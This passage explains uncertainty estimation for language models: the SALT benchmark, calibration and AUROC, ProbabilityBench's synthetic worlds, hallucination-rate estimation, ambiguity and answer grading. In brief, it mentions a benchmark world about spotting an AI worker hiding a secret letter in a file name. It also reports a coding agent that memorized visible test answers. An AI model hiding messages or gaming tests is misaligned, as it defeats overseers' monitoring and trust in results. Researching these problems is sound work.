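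Matching by position can mislabel units if the model skips one. If it writes 16, 13, 25, the script compares 13 with 20 and 25 with 13 and marks both wrong. Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment algorithm that allows gaps, which would match all three numbers. It raised the measured accuracy, especially on logic problems. They kept strict position matching for their main results because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error. That rule is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it can distort the evaluation of confidence scores. The model may have calculated 25 correctly and justifiably given it a high confidence score, which the test then counts as a mistake.

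### SALT

The benchmark that Amit and colleagues built this way is called SALT, for Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target. Its six main tasks contain 54,797 units.

| Task | What the model has to write | Outputs | Units | Units per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
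| Code | What a Python function returns for a given input | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
| DNA translation | A sequence with A and T swapped, and C and G swapped | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
| Words collection | All words of one category in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

Each task has equal weight in the overall results, so the 863 matrix entries together count as much as the 28,972 DNA letters. Results for two further tasks, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, appear separately because fewer models completed them.

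The study covered more than 50 models, from open ones with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It measured precision, the share of the units a model wrote that are correct. Average precision was 68.0% on code, 39.5% on logic and 37.8% on DNA, where the rule is trivial but the sequences are long. Model rankings on these tasks were similar to those on established benchmarks. The Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.84 with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.85 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

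### Which scores did best

Amit and colleagues compared P(True) and stated confidence with eight scores based on token probabilities. For P(True) and stated confidence, they either asked the model to judge every unit in a single prompt or asked about the whole answer and gave each unit the same result. Each comparison of two scores used over 500 pairs of results, matched by model, task and prompt.

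The likelihood-based scores were significantly better at both ranking and calibration. The sum of a unit's log-probabilities ranked units best, probably because it penalizes longer units, and each extra token in a number is another chance of error.

SALT is a favourable setting for likelihood because the model cannot split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. The study did not test self-consistency, semantic entropy or probes, so it doesn't show how likelihood compares with them.

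Several likelihood scores were almost equally well calibrated, with the highest token probability in the unit narrowly first. The measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts units into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct units, giving more weight to fuller bins. If one bin has 60 units with an average confidence of 0.9 and 70% correct, and the other has 40 units with an average confidence of 0.5 and 45% correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

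The uncorrected scores became less reliable as an answer went on. The ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an output to over 0.5 near the end. An operator who reads such a score as a probability would therefore need to correct it differently for late units than for early ones.

Binned calibration lowered ECE more than any other correction. It divides the range of scores into 5, 10 or 100 equal bins and replaces each score with the share of training units in the same bin that were correct. But it made ranking worse. If 70% of training units with scores between 0.9 and 1 were correct, new units with scores of 0.92 and 0.99 both get 0.7, so the filter can no longer rank one above the other. A bin with few training units may even get a lower value than a bin of lower scores by chance. The S-shaped rescaling described earlier avoids both problems because it never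 changes the order. Operators who prefer bins can show users the binned value and still filter by the original score.

### Ranking across outputs and within one output

A unit-level AUROC can compare units from all outputs together, or only units from the same output. Amit and colleagues call these macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC. The results can be very different, as in this example with an easy matrix product and a hard one:

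| Output | Scores of correct entries | Scores of wrong entries | AUROC within the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Hard | 0.62 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.67 |

The average AUROC within an output is 0.5, no better than chance. When all eight entries are pooled, 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The pooled figure is higher because the score separates the easy product from the hard one, and most of the correct entries are in the easy one. The score doesn't help find the wrong entries within either product.

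This is close to what happened on SALT. For many models, the AUROC within an output was between 0.45 and 0.7. Comparing units from the same output removes differences in difficulty between questions, which confidence scores often detect best. Skipped units make the problem worse because every later unit in that output may get the wrong label. Amit and colleagues don't claim a full explanation. They also found that the scores of correct and wrong units overlapped heavily on the matrix and DNA tasks.

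Across outputs, the scores ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, significantly better than single units. The difference was small for DNA and much larger for words collection. On the ARC-AGI grids, the scores also generally ranked lines and whole answers better than single cells.

The right measure depends on whether the filter acts on whole answers or on parts of them. Accepting or rejecting whole answers requires a score that ranks well across outputs. Deleting or highlighting doubtful parts requires a score that ranks well within an output, and a high macro-AUROC is not evidence that it does.

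### Reasoning makes answers better and their scores less informative

Amit and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, only one of which was trained to reason before answering. Other pairs used the same model with two prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step working (chain-of-thought prompting). Reasoning improved precision by 78.2% and ECE by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These changes are relative, so a precision of 0.40 would rise to 0.71, and an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.61.

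All of the figures show a loss in AUROC, but its size is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives median losses of only about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 11.6% for both together. A 5% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.76, which is far less worrying.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on real multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the model's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of its token probabilities from 0.86 to 0.77. Across the paper's wider tests, detection methods based on agreement among samples held up better than those based on internal states or self-assessment.

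Reasoning can be worth keeping on even if it lowers AUROC. With reasoning, Llama had a risk of 2.3% when it answered every question. Without reasoning, even a perfect filter would have to withhold 7% of the answers to get the risk that low. The errors that remain after reasoning are also different, and may be harder to detect.

Part of the loss probably arises because SALT's likelihood scores cover only the final answer, not the working. Ma and colleagues tested five models on three sets of maths problems, and in all 15 combinations the mean token probability had a lower ECE over the whole output than over the answer alone. As the working went on, average token probability tended to rise in solutions that ended correctly and fall in those that didn't. Scoring the working might therefore recover some of the lost ranking accuracy on SALT, although nobody has reported testing this.

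#### Does reasoning itself improve calibration?

Amit and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether reasoning improves calibration directly or only by raising precision. One regression estimates how much reasoning raises precision, and a second estimates how ECE depends on both reasoning and precision. Reasoning lowered ECE by 0.0995 through its effect on precision (95% interval 0.058 to 0.151). Its direct effect was an increase of 0.005 (−0.026 to 0.049), which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that reasoning improves calibration only by making more answers correct.

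The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A related check in the paper compared only nine reasoning models with 35 others. The paper also found that ECE fell as precision rose among models below 60% precision, but rose with precision among models above 60%. A linear regression cannot capture this V-shape.

Results for stated confidence show the opposite pattern. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, sometimes despite lower accuracy. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart without reasoning, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 vs. 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643). Precision can't explain that improvement. Reasoning may therefore make answer-token probabilities less useful as a score while making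 stated confidence more useful.

Stated confidence also combines well with agreement. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. On maths, stated confidence from one sample had an average AUROC of 0.71. Averaging it with the agreement between two samples gave 0.84, more than either score reached alone with eight samples. For filtering whole answers from a reasoning model, this combination is worth trying before relying on answer-token likelihood.

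### How earlier errors affect later ones

In SALT outputs, units that follow many errors are more often wrong. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, only about half of the next ones were correct. This could just mean that hard questions produce errors throughout, so Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on the DNA task. There, each letter's correct value depends only on the input, so changing one letter doesn't change the correct values of the others.

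They took an output, chose a position, and altered some of the letters before it, either replacing correct letters with random wrong ones or correcting wrong letters. The model then wrote the letter at that position again, and they compared the new letter with the one it wrote after the unaltered text. The analysis covered 51,260 cases.

Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while repairing them raised it by 12. The share of correct letters in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Amit and colleagues point out that the random substitutions may differ from the errors models naturally make.

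Accuracy also fell as sequences got longer, though the experiment didn't vary length directly. In Amit and colleagues' fitted model, the chance of a correct next letter after an entirely correct sequence fell from 0.92 at the start to about 0.23 at the longest lengths. They describe the effect of length as bounded because 95% of the decline had occurred by about the 67th letter.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect with a running sum. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and at every turn it looked up a new word and added its number to the total. When the researchers put more errors into the model's earlier replies, its accuracy at turn 100 fell. This happened in larger models too, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier reply was wrong. In SALT, reasoning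 models also made more errors after earlier ones, but that comparison was observational and may partly reflect hard questions. The type of step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter that only went up by one, which is simpler than looking up a number and adding it.

The timing of the check therefore matters for a filter that works on parts of an answer. Deleting a wrong unit from a finished answer leaves in place the later units that it influenced. A filter that runs during generation could stop at the first doubtful unit and release only what came before, or have the model rewrite that unit before continuing. Both options need a score that can find the first error within an output, which is where the likelihood scores on SALT were weakest.

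### Do the results carry over to real benchmarks?

Amit and colleagues tested whether SALT can help choose a score for other tasks by ranking the eight likelihood scores on SALT, AIME and MMLU-Pro. With SALT measured by line, the Spearman correlation between the SALT and AIME rankings was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement was weaker for single units and varied with the calibration method. Agreement with MMLU-Pro was weak throughout.

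Serious mistakes are possible even with a correlation of 0.68. If the best of eight scores in one ranking comes last in another, and the other scores stay in the same order, the correlation is still 0.33. Some of the eight scores also rank outputs identically, such as perplexity and its logarithm.

The weak agreement with MMLU-Pro may be weak evidence about SALT. If the scored answer is an option letter that is a single token, the sum, mean, median and maximum of its token probabilities all rank answers identically. Most of the differences between the scores then disappear, and their remaining order is largely arbitrary. Either way, SALT is useful for narrowing down a list of likelihood scores, but the final choice requires labelled answers from the real task.

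### What single-answer tasks leave out

Exact matching works only if there is one acceptable way to write the answer. Many computable problems have several solutions, such as finding the shortest route between two places when two routes tie. *BeyondBench* (2025) handles these with programs that check whether a solution satisfies the problem, so a valid but unexpected answer counts as correct. Similar programs can check code and text with formal constraints, but none exist for most explanations or summaries.

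SALT's tasks also give the model everything it needs in the prompt. The model's errors are therefore slips in calculation, copying or logic, and a filter that catches them may not catch errors caused by false information the model learned in training. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that success on their running-sum task is necessary for reliable work on long real tasks but doesn't guarantee it.

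Finally, the input fully determines each answer, so the Bayes error is zero and a perfect system would never need to abstain. These tasks therefore can't test whether a score reflects uncertainty that no model could remove. Testing that requires questions with random outcomes.

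## Synthetic tasks with known probabilities

Suppose a model gives a company a 70% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year, and the company then defaults. The default could have happened under any true probability above zero, so it can't show whether 70% was right. Nobody can rerun the year to count how often the company would have defaulted.

A calibration test groups all the forecasts of 70% and checks whether about 70% of those companies default, but it tests only the average. If half the companies had a true risk of 50% and the other half 90%, the forecasts would pass even though each was off by 20 points. A filter that could separate the two halves would be far more useful.

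Another option is log loss, the logarithmic penalty introduced with G-NLL, but part of this loss is unavoidable. If the true risk is 70%, even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.61 nats. With real data, we don't know the true risk, so we can't tell whether an average loss of 0.65 comes from excellent forecasts of unpredictable events or poor forecasts of predictable ones.

### Computing the exact probability

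Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, solve this problem with simulated worlds. Each world has a set of hidden factors, a known probability for every combination of them, and a rule that turns each combination into an outcome. A program describes some of the factors in a short memo and leaves out the rest. Several combinations can produce the same memo but different outcomes, so the exact probability is

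P(outcome | memo) = (total probability of the combinations that give this memo and this outcome) ÷ (total probability of the combinations that give this memo).

In the credit-risk world, a company defaults if

cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due,

where R is a random adjustment that never appears in the memo. It is 0 with probability 0.76, −1 or 1 with probability 0.09 each, and −3 or 3 with probability 0.03 each.

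For example, a company in an economic expansion has moderate cash generation (5 units), limited access to refinancing (0), heavy debt service (3) and a lot of principal due soon (6). It owes 9 units and has 5, plus a cash buffer that the memo omits.

| Hidden cash buffer | Share of such companies | Resources before R | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (1) | 48% | 6 | 97% |
| Moderate (3) | 27% | 8 | 88% |
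| Substantial (5) | 25% | 10 | 3% |

The exact probability of default is 0.48 × 0.97 + 0.27 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.71. A model's estimate of 70% for this memo is almost exactly right, whether or not the company defaults.

The probability of default depends on which facts the memo includes. If it also included the cash buffer, the probability would be 97%, 88% or 3%, depending on the buffer. If it left out both the buffer and the principal, the probability would be 20%, because most companies in this world have less principal due soon.

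The wording of the memo must not change the probability, so each visible attribute has its own fixed phrase, and nothing in the text depends on the hidden factors. A program can recover each visible attribute exactly from its phrase. The memos also contain eight irrelevant details, such as the number of employees, which a model has to learn to ignore.

### The best possible filter

With exact probabilities, we can also calculate the lowest risk that any filter could reach. For example, a synthetic task might have four equally common kinds of case, in which the more likely of two outcomes has a probability of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 or 0.50. The best possible system always predicts the more likely outcome, so its error rates on the four kinds are 5%, 20%, 40% and 50%, which average to a Bayes error of 28.75%. The best possible filter releases the most predictable cases first.

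| Coverage | Kinds of case released | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.95, 0.80 | 12.5% |
| 75% | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 21.7% |
| 100% | All four | 28.75% |

A 10% risk target requires a coverage between those in the first two rows. At coverage c, the released errors are 0.25 × 0.05 from the first kind of case and (c − 0.25) × 0.20 from the second. Setting their sum equal to 0.10c gives c = 0.375. The filter then releases all the cases of the first kind and a random half of the second. Releasing more would push the risk above 10% unless the filter had information that the text doesn't contain.

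Even this filter has an AUROC of only 0.74. Its prediction-rejection ratio is only 0.59, because the ratio compares it with a perfect filter, which would need the outcomes in advance. An AUROC of 0.74 can therefore be the best possible result on a task with random outcomes, but it would leave a lot of room for improvement on SALT, where the prompt fully determines the answer.

Researchers can use these worlds to calculate, without sampling outcomes, how much a poor score increases risk. If a filter ranked the 0.60 cases above the 0.80 cases, its risk at half coverage would be 22.5%, 10 percentage points above the minimum.

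### What ProbabilityBench measured

The benchmark appeared in October 2026 and has two worlds besides credit risk. In the peer-review world, a model predicts whether a journal or conference will accept a submission, based on qualities such as novelty and technical validity. In the covert-transfer world, it judges whether an AI worker hid a secret letter in a file name. Each world has three settings that reveal progressively less information.

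| World | Bayes error, most information | Bayes error, middle setting | Bayes error, least information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Covert transfer | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

The middle setting in the credit-risk world hides the cash buffer. Its Bayes error is still 9.9% when Dai and colleagues remove the random adjustment R, so most of the unavoidable error in this setting comes from the missing information.

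They tested 16 models in the middle setting. Eight were generative models, which write out a probability, and eight were "decision models" designed to return one directly. Every model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for 300 new memos per world, in each of three runs. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the exact probability p and the stated probability q:

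KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence equals the avoidable part of the expected log loss, so zero is perfect. For the company with a 71% risk, stating 70% gives a divergence of 0.0002 and stating 90% gives 0.14.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in the peer-review world, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. Decision models made up ten of the fourteen results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. These rankings compare averages over three runs, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

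More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, increasing the number from zero to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, from 0.248 to 0.203 (lower is better), but raised that of the generative model GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna's probabilities were less accurate than always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would give a divergence of about 0.36 based on the benchmark's published entropies.

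*ProbabilityBench* scores probabilities but doesn't compare filters. A model with zero divergence would give the best possible filter, but among imperfect models, the one with the lowest divergence won't necessarily rank outputs best. Researchers could use the exact probabilities to plot each model's risk-coverage curve next to the best possible one, and could add scores the benchmark leaves out, such as P(True) or agreement among samples.

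### Testing the measures themselves

Known probabilities can also show whether a measure of uncertainty works. Suppose a model states 70% for each of 100 separate events, and the true probability of each is 70%. By chance, the share of events that happen will typically differ from 70% by about 4 points, so even a perfect forecaster gets a calibration error above zero.

Dai and colleagues found this problem with multicalibration error, which checks calibration separately within many groups and takes the largest gap. They used about 50 groups per world, such as companies in one sector. The true probabilities have zero error, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size because the largest of many noisy gaps is rarely zero. A small calibration error on a real test is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the model. Running the same test on outcomes simulated from the model's stated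 probabilities would show how much error chance alone produces.

They also tested two methods that estimate the Bayes error from how often similar cases have different outcomes. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true value, especially when the memos revealed the most. Few cases had close neighbours, so the methods counted differences between cases as randomness. On a real task, an operator could wrongly conclude from such an estimate that no better filter is possible.

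Repeated labels for the same case only partly reveal its true probability. If every case has a true probability of 50% and receives two labels, about a quarter of the cases will have 0% positive labels, half will have 50%, and a quarter will have 100%. The cases then seem to differ in probability although they don't. This spurious spread shrinks with more labels per case, but not with more cases.

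The exact probabilities also revealed cheating. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers while it wrote a program to predict defaults. The program stored the answers and got 100% of the observed outcomes right. Under the exact probabilities, its decisions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% possible from the memos, because it had memorized the outcomes of a single random draw.

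### The posterior hallucination rate

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) used simulated data to test whether how often a model will hallucinate can be estimated from its own predictions. The paper studied in-context learning, in which a prompt contains solved examples of a task followed by a new question. It treated the examples as generated by an unknown rule that gives every possible answer a probability.

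An answer is a hallucination under their definition if it falls outside a set of likely answers that holds at least 1 − ε of the probability under the rule. If ε is 0.05 and the rule gives a bell curve, the set can be the middle 95%. The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model's answer falls outside the set for the true rule. That rule is unknown in practice, so the posterior hallucination rate averages over all possible rules, weighted by how probable each is given the examples:

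PHR = average over rules f, given the examples, of P(the model's answer is unlikely under f).

A language model doesn't provide a list of rules with their probabilities. The algorithm instead has the model imagine further examples, which stand in for one possible rule:

1. Start with the examples in the prompt and have the model generate more questions and answers of the same kind.
2. Add these to the prompt, sample answers to the real question, and record their log-probabilities. The value that cuts off the lowest ε of them is the cutoff.
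3. Sample answers using the original prompt, and find the share whose log-probability under the longer prompt is below the cutoff.
4. Repeat with new imagined examples and average the shares.

Suppose the task is to label news stories by topic, and that after one set of generated examples the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.90, "Olympics" 0.08 and "World" 0.02. With ε = 0.05, the cutoff is the log-probability of "Olympics", so only "World" counts as a hallucination. If the model answers "World" 15% of the time with the original prompt, the hallucination rate for this round is 15%. When the prompt's examples leave the task unclear, the model generates examples of different tasks in different rounds, and its answers fit many of those tasks poorly.

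Jesson and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict new points on random, noisy curves from earlier points. They knew each curve, so they could compute the true hallucination rate and compare it with their estimate. Over 200 test curves, the estimate followed the true rate closely when the prompt contained few points, and both fell as the number of points increased. With many points, the estimate was too low. They attribute this partly to differences between the model's predictions and the ideal ones, and partly to the difference between the average rate over plausible curves and the rate for the actual curve.

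They then tested Llama-2-7B on six language tasks. The true hallucination rate was unavailable, so they compared the estimate with a rate computed from real extra examples instead of generated ones. The two rates agreed on all six tasks. This is fairly weak evidence, because the same model determined what counted as a hallucination for both rates.

Predicting the actual error rate is a harder test of the estimate. With ε raised to 0.75, so that only very probable answers passed, the estimate followed the error rate on sentiment, subjectivity and news topics. It failed on a task that involved matching medical questions and on two inference tasks, where the model did little better than guessing. The method assumes that the model's predictions are close to those of an ideal reasoner with the same examples, so it is least reliable when the model can't do the task. It also takes a lot of computation.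 The language tests used ten rounds per question, each with five examples generated by the model and 100 sampled answers.

### When several answers are right

In a simulated world, the exact probabilities separate chance from ignorance. Scores based on agreement or entropy can't make this distinction, which causes trouble when a question has several valid answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain the problem by splitting the total uncertainty into two parts. If p\* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's,

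cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The aleatoric part is H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If only one answer is correct, H(p\*) is zero and the epistemic part is −ln of the probability the model gives to that answer. High spread then implies high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the model gives no answer more than 40%, the correct answer gets at most 40%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.92 nats. Low spread usually means low epistemic uncertainty, though the model may have put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

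Neither link holds when several answers are valid. For example, a model asked to name one component of the fire triangle can correctly answer heat, fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues put the true probabilities at 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that matches them has an entropy of 1.1 nats and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives "heat" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.11 but an epistemic uncertainty of 1.9. Ranking the two models by entropy therefore puts them in the wrong order. No formula based only on the model's answer distribution can fix this, because the same distribution could be exactly right for one question and badly wrong for another.

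#### Listing every answer or giving one

The effect on a filter depends on what the prompt asks for. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) collected 2,042 questions that clearly require more than one answer, such as who all the judges were in a talent show's first season. The model had to list every answer at once. The table compares the average AUROC on these questions with the average on similar single-answer questions, across world knowledge, maths and common sense.

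| Score | One answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each answer's first token | 0.664 | 0.612 |
| Stated confidence | 0.624 | 0.594 |
| Agreement among five responses | 0.787 | 0.781 |

The token-based score came from a different set of models than the other two, so the drop within each row is more informative than the gaps between rows. The agreement score barely dropped. This makes sense because asking for a full list replaces many valid answers with one correct set, so a model that knows all three judges can list the same three every time.

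Tomov and colleagues instead asked for one answer at a time. They used 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous search questions. To estimate the true distributions, they counted how often each answer appears in Wikipedia together with the question's subject, and used an entailment model to check that the passages state the fact. The fire-triangle probabilities come from counts of 31, 32 and 25.

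They measured how often a score correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for the base Gemma 3 12B model. TriviaQA, where each question has one correct answer, is included for comparison.

| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
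| SAR | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The loss also occurred in larger models. Semantic entropy scored 0.69 on MAQA with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.52 with the 27-billion-parameter version. Small models often gave scattered answers because they didn't know the answer, so spread still indicated ignorance. It did so less in larger models, which knew more of the valid answers. Counting mentions in two other text collections instead of Wikipedia gave similar results.

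These results don't show that the scores fail as filters. The model that almost always answers "heat" has high epistemic uncertainty under this definition, but its answer is correct, and a filter should release it. How often Wikipedia mentions heat or oxygen doesn't affect which of them is right. The results matter more for testing whether a model understands the full range of answers, or for comparing uncertainty across questions with different numbers of valid answers.

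#### Predicting errors on ambiguous questions

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested filtering more directly. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the valid answers, and trained a small network to predict errors from one or more uncertainty scores. They then added a signal for whether the question was ambiguous, taken from either the dataset's labels or a separate classifier. They used this signal to weight two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B.

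| Score | AmbigQA: score alone | AmbigQA: predicted ambiguity | AmbigQA: labelled ambiguity | TriviaQA: score alone | TriviaQA: predicted ambiguity | TriviaQA: labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
| SAR | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.739 |
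| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

All the scores in the table were useful on AmbigQA, whereas Tomov and colleagues found near-random results on MAQA. Semantic entropy did worst on both datasets, and CoCoA was the best single score. CoCoA uses agreement with the released answer, as does the repetition score that did well in the 2023 study by Cole and colleagues. For ambiguous questions, this agreement looks like a safer choice than the spread over all answers.

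Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that knowing about ambiguity improves error prediction. The gains are small for the best scores, and ambiguity may not explain the larger ones. For semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a classifier's ambiguity predictions raised the ratio by 0.118, while the ambiguity labels raised it by only 0.032. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.62 for ambiguity on that dataset, and its inputs include uncertainty features, so it may have helped mainly by adding general information about how hard a question was. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest instead that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

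One of their examples raises the same doubt. The question of how many levels Pac-Man has can be answered with 256, or with 21 if one counts only those before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted chance of error was 73.8% with semantic entropy alone and fell to 0.0% when the ambiguity signal was added. But the classifier gave this question an ambiguity of only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the question of how many lines a sonnet has. The researchers also chose settings on the same questions they used to report the AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, which probably makes those results somewhat optimistic.

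A model can be less likely to err on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. A third dataset included yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Either answer to these counted as correct, so Qwen3-14B was marked correct on every ambiguous question but on only 56% of the clear ones. The ambiguity label alone was nearly enough to identify the errors, and adding it to semantic entropy raised the ratio from 0.086 to 0.968. The test had only 100 questions, and the result depends on a grader that accepts both answers.

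A user who meant one particular interpretation would not accept both, so asking what they meant can be better than releasing or withholding an answer. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model make medical questions vague, for example by removing clinical details. Accuracy fell on the vague versions. They trained a probe to detect vagueness from the model's activations before it answered, so that the system could ask for clarification. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four open models. Real users may be vague in different ways from a rewriting model, so the probe would need testing on their questions too.

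## Real language tasks: deciding which answers are correct

Most questions people ask a language model have no accompanying program that computes the answer. Testing a filter on them requires a correctness function, which is a rule or judge that labels each output correct or incorrect. In question answering, this function usually compares the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset.

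*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. To decide which answers were correct, 39% of the papers used a language model as the judge, 28% used word overlap, 21% used exact or near-exact matching and 16% used learned similarity, with some papers using several methods. Only six relied on human labels. Of the 61 that labelled answers automatically, 14 checked the labels against human judgement.

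### How the functions grade the same answer

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It suits numbers and option letters but rejects most full-sentence answers.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit, so the researcher must choose a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. The length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer is the precision, and its length divided by the number of words in the reference is the recall. F1 is their harmonic mean. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching runs of up to four words.

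Learned similarity measures compare embeddings instead of words. BERTScore, for example, matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. A language-model judge is given the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. AlignScore is a smaller model trained to check whether one text agrees with another. For code, a program can run unit tests and label the output correct if it passes them all, which requires no reference answer.

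*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples of these functions disagreeing. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813". Only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so the precision is 1/12, the recall is 1 and the F1 is 0.15. In the other, the model said a television season had "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes".

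| Correctness function | Sentence ending in "1813" | "23 episodes" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | correct (0.15) | correct (0.50) |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | wrong (0.15) | correct (0.50) |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | correct (1.00) | wrong (0.50) |
| BLEU, common implementation | wrong (0) | wrong (0) |
| A person comparing meanings | correct | wrong |

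At a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L F1 misclassifies both answers. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words containing that word has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so no answer longer than five words can pass. Using recall avoids this problem, but a list of guesses such as "1811, 1812 or 1813" would also pass.

The zeros for BLEU come from how the software handles short texts. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the implementations commonly used in this field return a BLEU score of zero if either text has fewer than four words, and a ROUGE-2 score of zero if either has fewer than two. Most reference answers in their question-answering datasets have only one or two words.

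### How well the labels match human judgement

Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The annotators decided only whether each answer meant the same as the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge. Labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge model and from AlignScore matched the human labels most closely, followed by those from ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. For ROUGE-L F1 and sentence embeddings, agreement with the human labels depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

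AlignScore did less well in tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, where it ranked the uncertainty scores differently from both the judges and the word-overlap measures. The researchers used AlignScore's default settings and suspect that adjusting them would help.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between graders, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Ilia and Aziz's study, two people who graded the same answers had a kappa of 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions. Even human labels therefore contain some noise, especially when a question has several readings.

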